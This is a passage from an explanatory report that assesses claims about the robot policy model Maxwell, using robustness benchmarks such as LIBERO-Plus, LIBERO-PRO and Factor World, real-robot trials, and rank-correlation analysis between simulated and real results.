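Computing would not be a serious obstacle to rerunning the test on a model of Maxwell's size. Choi and colleagues took 14 hours to run 2,000 LIBERO episodes, one after another, on a model with seven billion parameters. At the same speed, 2,500 episodes would take less than 18 hours. If an outsider used the original settings with new starting arrangements, chance alone could make the two scores differ by up to about 1.8 points, so a result between roughly 90 and 94 would support the institute's claim.

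An outsider could also train the model again, which would test the whole method instead of one finished set of weights. Evo-1's developers have published their Meta-World demonstrations and training commands for this purpose. But the example commands train the action head for 5,000 steps and then the whole model for 80,000, while the supplement to *Evo-1* gives 10,000 and 65,000. Someone who got a lower score would have to find out whether this difference was the reason.

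Outsiders can't run Maxwell themselves, because the institute doesn't appear to have released the weights or the code. They also can't train a new copy without a description of the model and its training data.

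## Testing the skill under changed conditions and on real robots

Even if an outsider reproduced Maxwell's score of 91.9, it would apply only to the camera angle, objects and instructions of the standard test. Researchers have built harder versions of LIBERO, the second benchmark in Maxwell's announcement, to test models when such conditions change. Models that succeed in more than 90% of episodes on the original have done worse on these versions. Depending on what changed, their success rates fell by as little as about ten points or dropped to nearly zero.

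### How repeated movements can earn a high score

LIBERO has 40 tasks in four groups of ten, called Spatial, Object, Goal and Long. In the usual test, a model learns from demonstrations of all 40 tasks and then attempts them. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that each task keeps the same scene, objects and instruction, and that the starting positions differ too little for a viewer to notice. A policy that moves the arm along nearly the same path every time can therefore succeed without locating the object.

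In Meta-World, where the positions vary more, a policy can still rely on a shortcut. If the camera never moves during training, a nut that appears 100 pixels from the left edge of the image is always on the same part of the table, and the policy can learn to send the gripper there. If someone then turns the camera slightly, the same nut appears at 140 pixels, and the gripper comes down beside it.

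A policy could also learn some Meta-World tasks without using the instruction, because the image alone identifies the task. For example, only one task involves a basketball hoop and only one involves a hammer.

A robustness test exposes such shortcuts by changing one condition, keeping the trained policy fixed, and measuring the drop in its success rate. *Decomposing the Generalization Gap in Imitation Learning for Visual Robotic Manipulation* (Xie, Lee and colleagues, 2023) calls this drop the generalization gap. If a policy gets the nut onto the peg in 90% of episodes with the old camera position and 30% with a new one, the gap is 60 percentage points.

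### One change at a time

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) varied seven conditions in *LIBERO-Plus*. They moved or turned the external camera, started the arm in a different pose, rewrote the instructions, changed the lighting, replaced the textures of the table and background, added noise or blur to the images, and changed the layout by moving the target object or putting extra objects around it. The benchmark has 10,030 variants of LIBERO's tasks, and developers usually run each variant once. The table shows the success rates (in per cent) of five models.

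| Condition | OpenVLA-OFT | OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | UniVLA | π0 | π0-Fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original LIBERO | 97.1 | 95.3 | 95.2 | 94.2 | 85.5 |
| Background | 93.3 | 93.6 | 81.0 | 81.4 | 73.2 |
| Lighting | 88.7 | 76.8 | 69.0 | 85.0 | 73.2 |
| Wording | 79.5 | 70.5 | 69.6 | 58.8 | 61.0 |
| Layout | 74.2 | 69.9 | 31.9 | 68.9 | 68.8 |
| Image noise | 75.8 | 49.9 | 21.2 | 79.0 | 74.4 |
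| Camera | 56.4 | 10.4 | 1.8 | 13.8 | 65.1 |
| Arm's starting pose | 31.9 | 38.7 | 46.2 | 6.0 | 21.6 |
| All variants | 69.6 | 55.8 | 42.9 | 53.6 | 61.6 |

OpenVLA-OFT and UniVLA are less than two points apart on the original test but almost 27 points apart on the changed tasks, mainly because UniVLA does much worse with new camera positions, image noise and changed layouts.

A robot at a fixed workbench would rarely face some of the more severe changes, such as a camera moved to twice its original distance or far around the side of the scene. Its operator can also usually control the arm's starting pose, so Xie and colleagues left that factor out of their study. The overall rate is therefore a better measure of how much a policy depends on its training conditions than of how reliable it would be in a particular factory.

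A camera on the robot's wrist makes a policy less dependent on the external one. When Fei and colleagues replaced the external camera's images with black frames, three models with wrist cameras still succeeded in 43.0%, 43.6% and 67.3% of episodes. With both cameras black, success was close to zero. LeRobot's version of Meta-World has only an external camera, so policies trained on it don't have this protection.

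Rewritten instructions did less harm than most other changes, but OpenVLA-OFT coped with the new wording largely by ignoring it. When Fei and colleagues gave the model no instruction at all, its success rate hardly changed on the Object tasks and fell sharply only on the Long tasks. They then asked for a different object in the same scene, such as the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup. Success fell almost to zero because the arm usually still went for the original object.

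### Moved objects and different tasks

Zhou and colleagues found similar behaviour in a task where the arm must put a bottle of salad dressing into a basket. When they replaced the bottle with alphabet soup, the arm picked up the soup. When they removed the bottle, the gripper closed on air where the bottle usually stood. An instruction made of random letters produced nearly the same movement as the real one.

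They also moved objects progressively farther from their usual positions. OpenVLA and π0 failed completely beyond 0.2 of the simulator's units. The newer π0.5 kept some success up to about 0.4 units.

Their benchmark, LIBERO-PRO, tests five kinds of change. Islam and colleagues used it to compare SUREFlow with three larger models. The table gives the average success rate (%) over the four groups of tasks, calculated from their detailed results.

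| Change | OpenVLA | π0 | π0.5 | SUREFlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects with a new colour, texture or size | 93 | 91 | 96 | 69 |
| Reworded instruction | 97 | 91 | 96 | 88 |
| New surroundings | 68 | 39 | 53 | 88 |
| Objects in new positions | 0 | 0 | 21 | 0 |
| Different task in the scene | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 52 | 44 | 53 | 49 |

SUREFlow's success rate falls from 92.5% on the original LIBERO to about 49% on LIBERO-PRO, averaged over five kinds of change. The rate was roughly 81% on three of them and zero on the other two. With restyled objects, one of the three, SUREFlow succeeded in 93% of episodes on the Goal tasks but only 21% on the Long ones.

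SUREFlow's average is comparable to those of models with three to seven billion parameters, as Islam and colleagues say, but the larger models also fail almost completely when the task changes. The average also depends on which changes the test includes. Without the new surroundings, SUREFlow's average would drop to 39%, while π0.5's would stay at 53%. Islam and colleagues call their figures normalized success rates. If "normalized" means relative to each model's result on unchanged tasks, SUREFlow's actual rate would be about 45%.

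### Several changes at once

A robot in a new workplace will usually face several changes at once. Fei and colleagues tested OpenVLA-OFT with pairs of changes and found that it succeeded less often than it would have if the two effects were independent. Xie and colleagues had earlier found that most pairs were about as hard as the harder change alone, so the effect of combining changes seems to depend on the model and the tasks.

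In *LIBERO-X* (2026), Wang, Zhang and colleagues trained five VLAs on a new set of 2,520 demonstrations, in which people steered the simulated arm through 600 tasks. They then tested the models while adding changes one after another, in five levels. The table shows the models' success rates in per cent.

| Level | Change added | π0.5 | Average of five models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | slightly different positions | 65.2 | 39.4 |
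| 2 | very different positions | 53.2 | 29.6 |
| 3 | rearranged scene with extra objects | 36.0 | 17.0 |
| 4 | new colours, textures, sizes and objects | 24.1 | 11.5 |
| 5 | reworded instructions | 18.0 | 8.2 |

The small changes in position only partly explain the low success rates at level 1. The training data also contain only about four demonstrations per task, compared with 50 in the original LIBERO, and each episode ends after 1.1 times the average human time. The drops between levels are therefore more informative than the rates. The largest average drop, 12.7 points, came at level 3, when the researchers rearranged the scene. At level 4, π0.5 succeeded in 28.9% of episodes with confusingly similar objects in the scene, but in only 7.2% with objects it had never seen.

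Wang and colleagues also tested a version of OpenVLA-OFT trained on more than 20,000 demonstrations from LIBERO-Plus. It succeeded in 0.9% of level 1 episodes, compared with 29.0% for the version trained on their own data. They conclude that varied movements matter more than the number of demonstrations. This may be right, but their data also covered tasks much closer to those in the test, which would have helped regardless of how varied the movements were.

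### How newer models hold up

Most of the models in these comparisons date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones have done much better on LIBERO-Plus. In Fei and colleagues' original comparison, the best model that hadn't trained on changed scenes reached 69.6%. In June 2026, ACE Robotics (2026) reported 89.0% for its model Kairos, 88.0% for ACoT-VLA and 85.7% for π0.5. Kairos's success rate was above 95% under changes in lighting, background and image noise. In October, *ΔWAM* (2026) reported 87.8% on LIBERO-Plus and 98.2% on the original LIBERO.

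*Recursive Video In-Context Learning for Agentic Robot* (2026) reports an even higher rate of 95.8%. The system takes the steps of a task from a recorded demonstration but locates the objects in its own camera images, so it can still use the demonstration when the viewpoint changes. However, the published percentages are consistent with a test of only 120 variants, of which it solved 115, rather than all 10,030. With so few episodes, its underlying rate could be about 91% to 98%.

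Some recent models are less robust. *Leap-VLA* (2026), from November, reports a 69.2% success rate for a model trained only on the original LIBERO, with 80.4% on the easiest variants and 53.3% on the hardest. The model in *Spike-driven Vision-Language-Action Model* (2026) was tested on both Meta-World's MT50 and LIBERO-Plus, and succeeded in 53.2% of LIBERO-Plus episodes.

Training on changed scenes can raise the score considerably. When Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on their additional demonstrations, its overall score rose from 67.9% to 79.5%. The score rose from 55.6% to 92.8% with new camera positions, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% with new starting poses. Comparing scores on LIBERO-Plus therefore requires knowing whether each model was trained on the kinds of change in the test.

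A high score on the original tasks is a poor guide to which model will perform best under changed conditions. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) compares six models under six of LIBERO-Plus's seven kinds of change. OpenPI, Physical Intelligence's openly available model, was the most robust. It succeeded in 85.3% of changed episodes, although several of the other models had scored higher on the original LIBERO. The six models' average success rate was only 58.3% with new camera views and 60.4% with changes to the robot.

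The improvement on LIBERO-Plus also doesn't mean that these models can do new tasks. *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compiles results for π0.5 from several sources. The model loses only 11.2 points on LIBERO-Plus, but it succeeds in only 0.75% of LIBERO-PRO episodes when the scene is familiar and the instruction is for a different task.

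Tang and colleagues compare Maxwell with their own version of Qwen3.8-27B, which reasons in words before every movement. They trained this model by reinforcement learning in simulation, without demonstrations. It receives camera images and the arm's state, and chooses where the hand should go next. Ordinary control software then moves the joints.

| Test | π0.5 | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| Original LIBERO | 96.9 | 74.4 |
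| LIBERO-Plus | 85.7 | 62.2 |
| LIBERO-PRO, objects swapped | 20.8 | 57.5 |
| LIBERO-PRO, different task | 0.75 | 57.4 |

π0.5 scores more than 22 points higher than the reasoning model on the original LIBERO, but the reasoning model would be the better choice for a job in which the requests change. It is slower, however, because each movement takes about 4.3 seconds of reasoning even on a very fast processor. It also has 27 billion parameters, compared with Maxwell's one billion.

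### A version of Meta-World with changed conditions

Xie and colleagues built a test of this kind on Meta-World in 2023. They noted that Meta-World includes many different movements but always shows the same table in the same position against the same background. Their version, Factor World, has 19 tasks and lets researchers change 11 conditions, including the lighting, the camera, the position of the table, and the textures and sizes of objects.

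The researchers used three tasks: picking up and placing a block, moving a block between bins, and opening a door. Meta-World's hand-written programs supplied the demonstrations, and small policies learned from images of 84 by 84 pixels. The researchers then tested each policy in 100 new environments for every changed condition. The largest gap was about 40 points with five training environments, and every gap was below ten points with 100. New camera positions and object textures were among the hardest changes, while new lighting and extra objects were among the easiest.

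These results show that varied training can make a Meta-World policy much more robust. But the policies were older and simpler than Maxwell, and each of the three tasks covers far less than MT50, so the results can't tell us how robust Maxwell is. There appear to be no published Factor World results for Maxwell, FabriVLA, SUREFlow or Evo-World, so it is unknown how much the leading models depend on Meta-World's fixed camera and table.

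### Maxwell's LIBERO result

The institute's only other published result is on the original LIBERO, which has none of these changes. Zhao reports that the team tested Maxwell on all four groups, with 40 tasks and 1,693 episodes, and its success rate reached 99.1% on some of the tasks. The article doesn't name those tasks or give an overall success rate, but Naked Science presented 99.1% as the overall rate.

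The difference matters because many models come close to 100% on part of LIBERO. *RoboSeed* (2026) describes a model that succeeded in all 500 episodes on the Object tasks but in 92.0% of episodes on the Long tasks, for an overall rate of 96.75%. The same model reached 80.0% on LIBERO-Plus. If Maxwell's 99.1% covers only one group of tasks, its results on the other 30 tasks could be much lower.

The number of episodes, 1,693, is also unusual, since a standard LIBERO test has 2,000. It equals the number of demonstrations in a widely used version of LIBERO's training data, which Physical Intelligence distributes. OpenVLA's developers replayed the original 2,000 demonstrations in the simulator and removed those that failed.

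This is unlikely to be a coincidence. The article may have confused the number of training demonstrations with that of test episodes, or the team may have started each test episode from the same arrangement as one of the demonstrations. If Maxwell had trained on those demonstrations, the result would show how well it handles familiar situations and wouldn't be comparable with a standard LIBERO score. There is no similar clue in the Meta-World result, because 2,500 is a common number for both training demonstrations and test episodes.

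### The claim of more than 200 tasks

Zhao's statement that Maxwell needs no further fine-tuning covers only the tasks in the demonstrations. Naked Science applied it to all 200-plus tasks that Maxwell can reportedly do.

As evidence, the article describes a few examples. In Meta-World, Maxwell moves a nut to a post, opens a cabinet door and a drawer by the handle, and carries objects from one container to another. In LIBERO, it turns on a stove and puts a kettle on it, places a cup in a microwave, puts a book in a storage box and puts chocolate in a drawer. Such examples show that a model can succeed at least once. To support the claim about 200 tasks, the institute would need to publish a list of the tasks with a success rate for each.

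Even such a list wouldn't show that Maxwell can do tasks outside its training data. A single version of π0.5 succeeds in 96.9% of episodes on LIBERO's 40 tasks but almost never completes a different task in the same scenes.

Zhao's article mentions no trial on a real robot and links none of its examples to a physical arm. Maxwell's suitability for computers on or near a robot is a design goal, not a test result. Yeniçağ rightly describes the transfer to real robots as a later step.

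### Testing on real robots

A policy on a real arm has to handle cameras that shift, motors that respond with a delay, and a steel nut that can slip or jam in ways the simulator doesn't calculate correctly. Somebody also has to put the objects back after every attempt, so real tests usually have far fewer episodes than simulated ones.

SUREFlow is one of the few models with both a Meta-World score and a published real-robot trial. Islam and colleagues had a Franka arm pick up a coloured cup and put it onto another of the same colour. They report an average success rate of 88.5% over 60 attempts, 20 for each of three colours. Sixty attempts can't give exactly 88.5%, and the nearest possible result is 53 successes, or 88.3%. The reported rate is close to SUREFlow's Meta-World score of 88.3, but the tests have little in common, because the trial had one real task and Meta-World has 50 simulated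 ones.

*One Token Per Frame* also reports experiments on both Meta-World and a real robot arm, which had to pick up a banana, fold a cloth and pull open a drawer. The researchers ran 20 trials per task under normal conditions and another 20 with different lighting, moved objects and unfamiliar items on the table. This let them measure the drop in performance on a real robot in the same way as in simulation.

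Changed conditions also cause problems on real robots. *LIBERO-VPro* (2026) describes trials of π0.5 and a second model, LaWAM, on two real-robot tasks. Both models did well under normal conditions but much worse under most of the visual disturbances, which included a missing camera view and two cameras showing contradictory scenes. When the external camera's image arrived late, the effect depended on the task.

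Tang and colleagues tested whether a model could go straight from simulation to a real robot. Their reasoning model had never trained on real data or on the two-armed robot in the trial. It had to pick up ten different objects and push blocks into a straight row. It succeeded in 18 of 30 attempts, compared with none for the same model before its robot training and seven for a version trained only on LIBERO. With 30 attempts, the true success rate could be from about 42% to 75%, but the improvement over zero is too large to be chance.

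Developers usually choose the tasks for such trials themselves, so 88.5% in one paper and 60% in another don't show which model is better. Public real-robot benchmarks address this problem. RoboChallenge, for example, tests every model on the same tasks with its own robots, which developers connect their models to over the internet. According to Zawya's *Entering the physical AI era*, Alibaba's Qwen-RobotManip led this benchmark when the company launched the model. Qwen-RobotManip had trained on more than 38,000 hours of data from robots, videos of people and synthetic examples.

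RoboArena works by direct comparison. Evaluators at several institutions run two policies on the same task, without knowing which is which, and record which did better. The results of many such comparisons give each policy a rating similar to the Elo rating in chess. On the usual Elo scale, the expected share of wins for policy A against policy B is:

*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A)/400))

Here *R*_A and *R*_B are their ratings. With a lead of 100 points, policy A should win about 64% of comparisons. Evaluators can choose their own tasks and surroundings, so the test covers more situations than a fixed list would. But a rating only measures how a policy compares with the others, so the best policy could still fail most of the time.

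The same model can lead rankings on both simulated and real robots. 机器之心's *多榜登顶，跨越仿真、真机与真实场景！无界动力发布并开源MWA-Phoenix隐空间世界模型基座* (2026) reports that MWA-Phoenix, a model from the Chinese company 无界动力, achieved leading results on LIBERO-Plus, LIBERO-PRO and the real-robot ranking of the RoboDojo benchmark. But one model leading several rankings isn't enough to show that they rank the other models similarly.

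### Whether simulated rankings predict real ones

The best test of a simulated benchmark is to run the same models on real robots and compare the two rankings. NVIDIA reports such a comparison for RoboLab, a simulated benchmark of 120 tabletop tasks. It describes the correlation between RoboLab's ranking and RoboArena's real-robot ratings as strong, and concludes that models rank the same way in both. But its leaderboard page doesn't give the size of the correlation.

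The tasks in RoboLab are much harder for current VLAs than those in the original LIBERO. In early December 2026, the top system, AMP1, succeeded in 86.0% of episodes, followed by SenseNova-RoboRSI with 57.1%. NVIDIA classes both as agents based on language models. The best VLA, BiMind v0.5, reached 49.2%, while π0.5 reached 28.0% and π0 only 5.0%. Because scores vary this much, RoboLab is more useful for ranking models than a test on which most score above 90%.

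GR00T N1.6, for example, has a published score of 97.0% on LIBERO, almost the same as π0.5's, but succeeds in only 7.2% of episodes on RoboLab, about a quarter of π0.5's rate. The two benchmarks used different trained versions of these models, so training could explain part of the gap. Still, the LIBERO scores alone would have given a buyer no reason to expect the gap.

Even a strong correlation leaves room for large errors about individual models. The usual measure for rankings is Spearman's coefficient:

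ρ = 1 − 6 Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

Here *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. The coefficient is 1 if the two orders are identical, 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

A high rank correlation can hide large changes in the ranks of individual models. Ranking the ten models in Fei and colleagues' study by their scores on the original LIBERO and then on LIBERO-Plus gives squared differences in rank that add up to 30, so ρ = 1 − 180/990 = 0.82. This strong correlation comes partly from weak models that are near the bottom of both lists. Yet π0-Fast moves from eighth place to fourth. It scores almost ten points below UniVLA on the original tasks and nearly 19 points above it on the changed ones.

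No comparable study appears to exist for Meta-World. Researchers would have to test many of the ranked models on the same real robot. The real-robot trials of SUREFlow and the model in *One Token Per Frame* used different robots and tasks, so they can't show whether a higher Meta-World score goes with better performance on a real arm.

The nearest evidence comes from Xie and colleagues, who compared Factor World with a real robot. The robot's policy had learned from more than 115,000 human demonstrations and had to pick up objects such as a drinks can from a counter. The table shows how its success rate changed.

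| Condition | Success rate on the real robot (%) |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 91.7 |
| New background | 88.9 |
| New lighting | 83.3 |
| New surrounding objects | 80.6 |
| New table texture | 52.8 |
| New camera angle | 45.8 |

The order of difficulty was similar in Factor World, where new table textures and camera positions were also harder than new lighting, backgrounds or surrounding objects. The main difference was that new backgrounds were harder in simulation than on the real robot, probably because the real training data already included many backgrounds. A simulator based on Meta-World can therefore help predict which changes will cause problems for a real robot. The experiment didn't test whether it can also predict which of two models will work better on a real robot.
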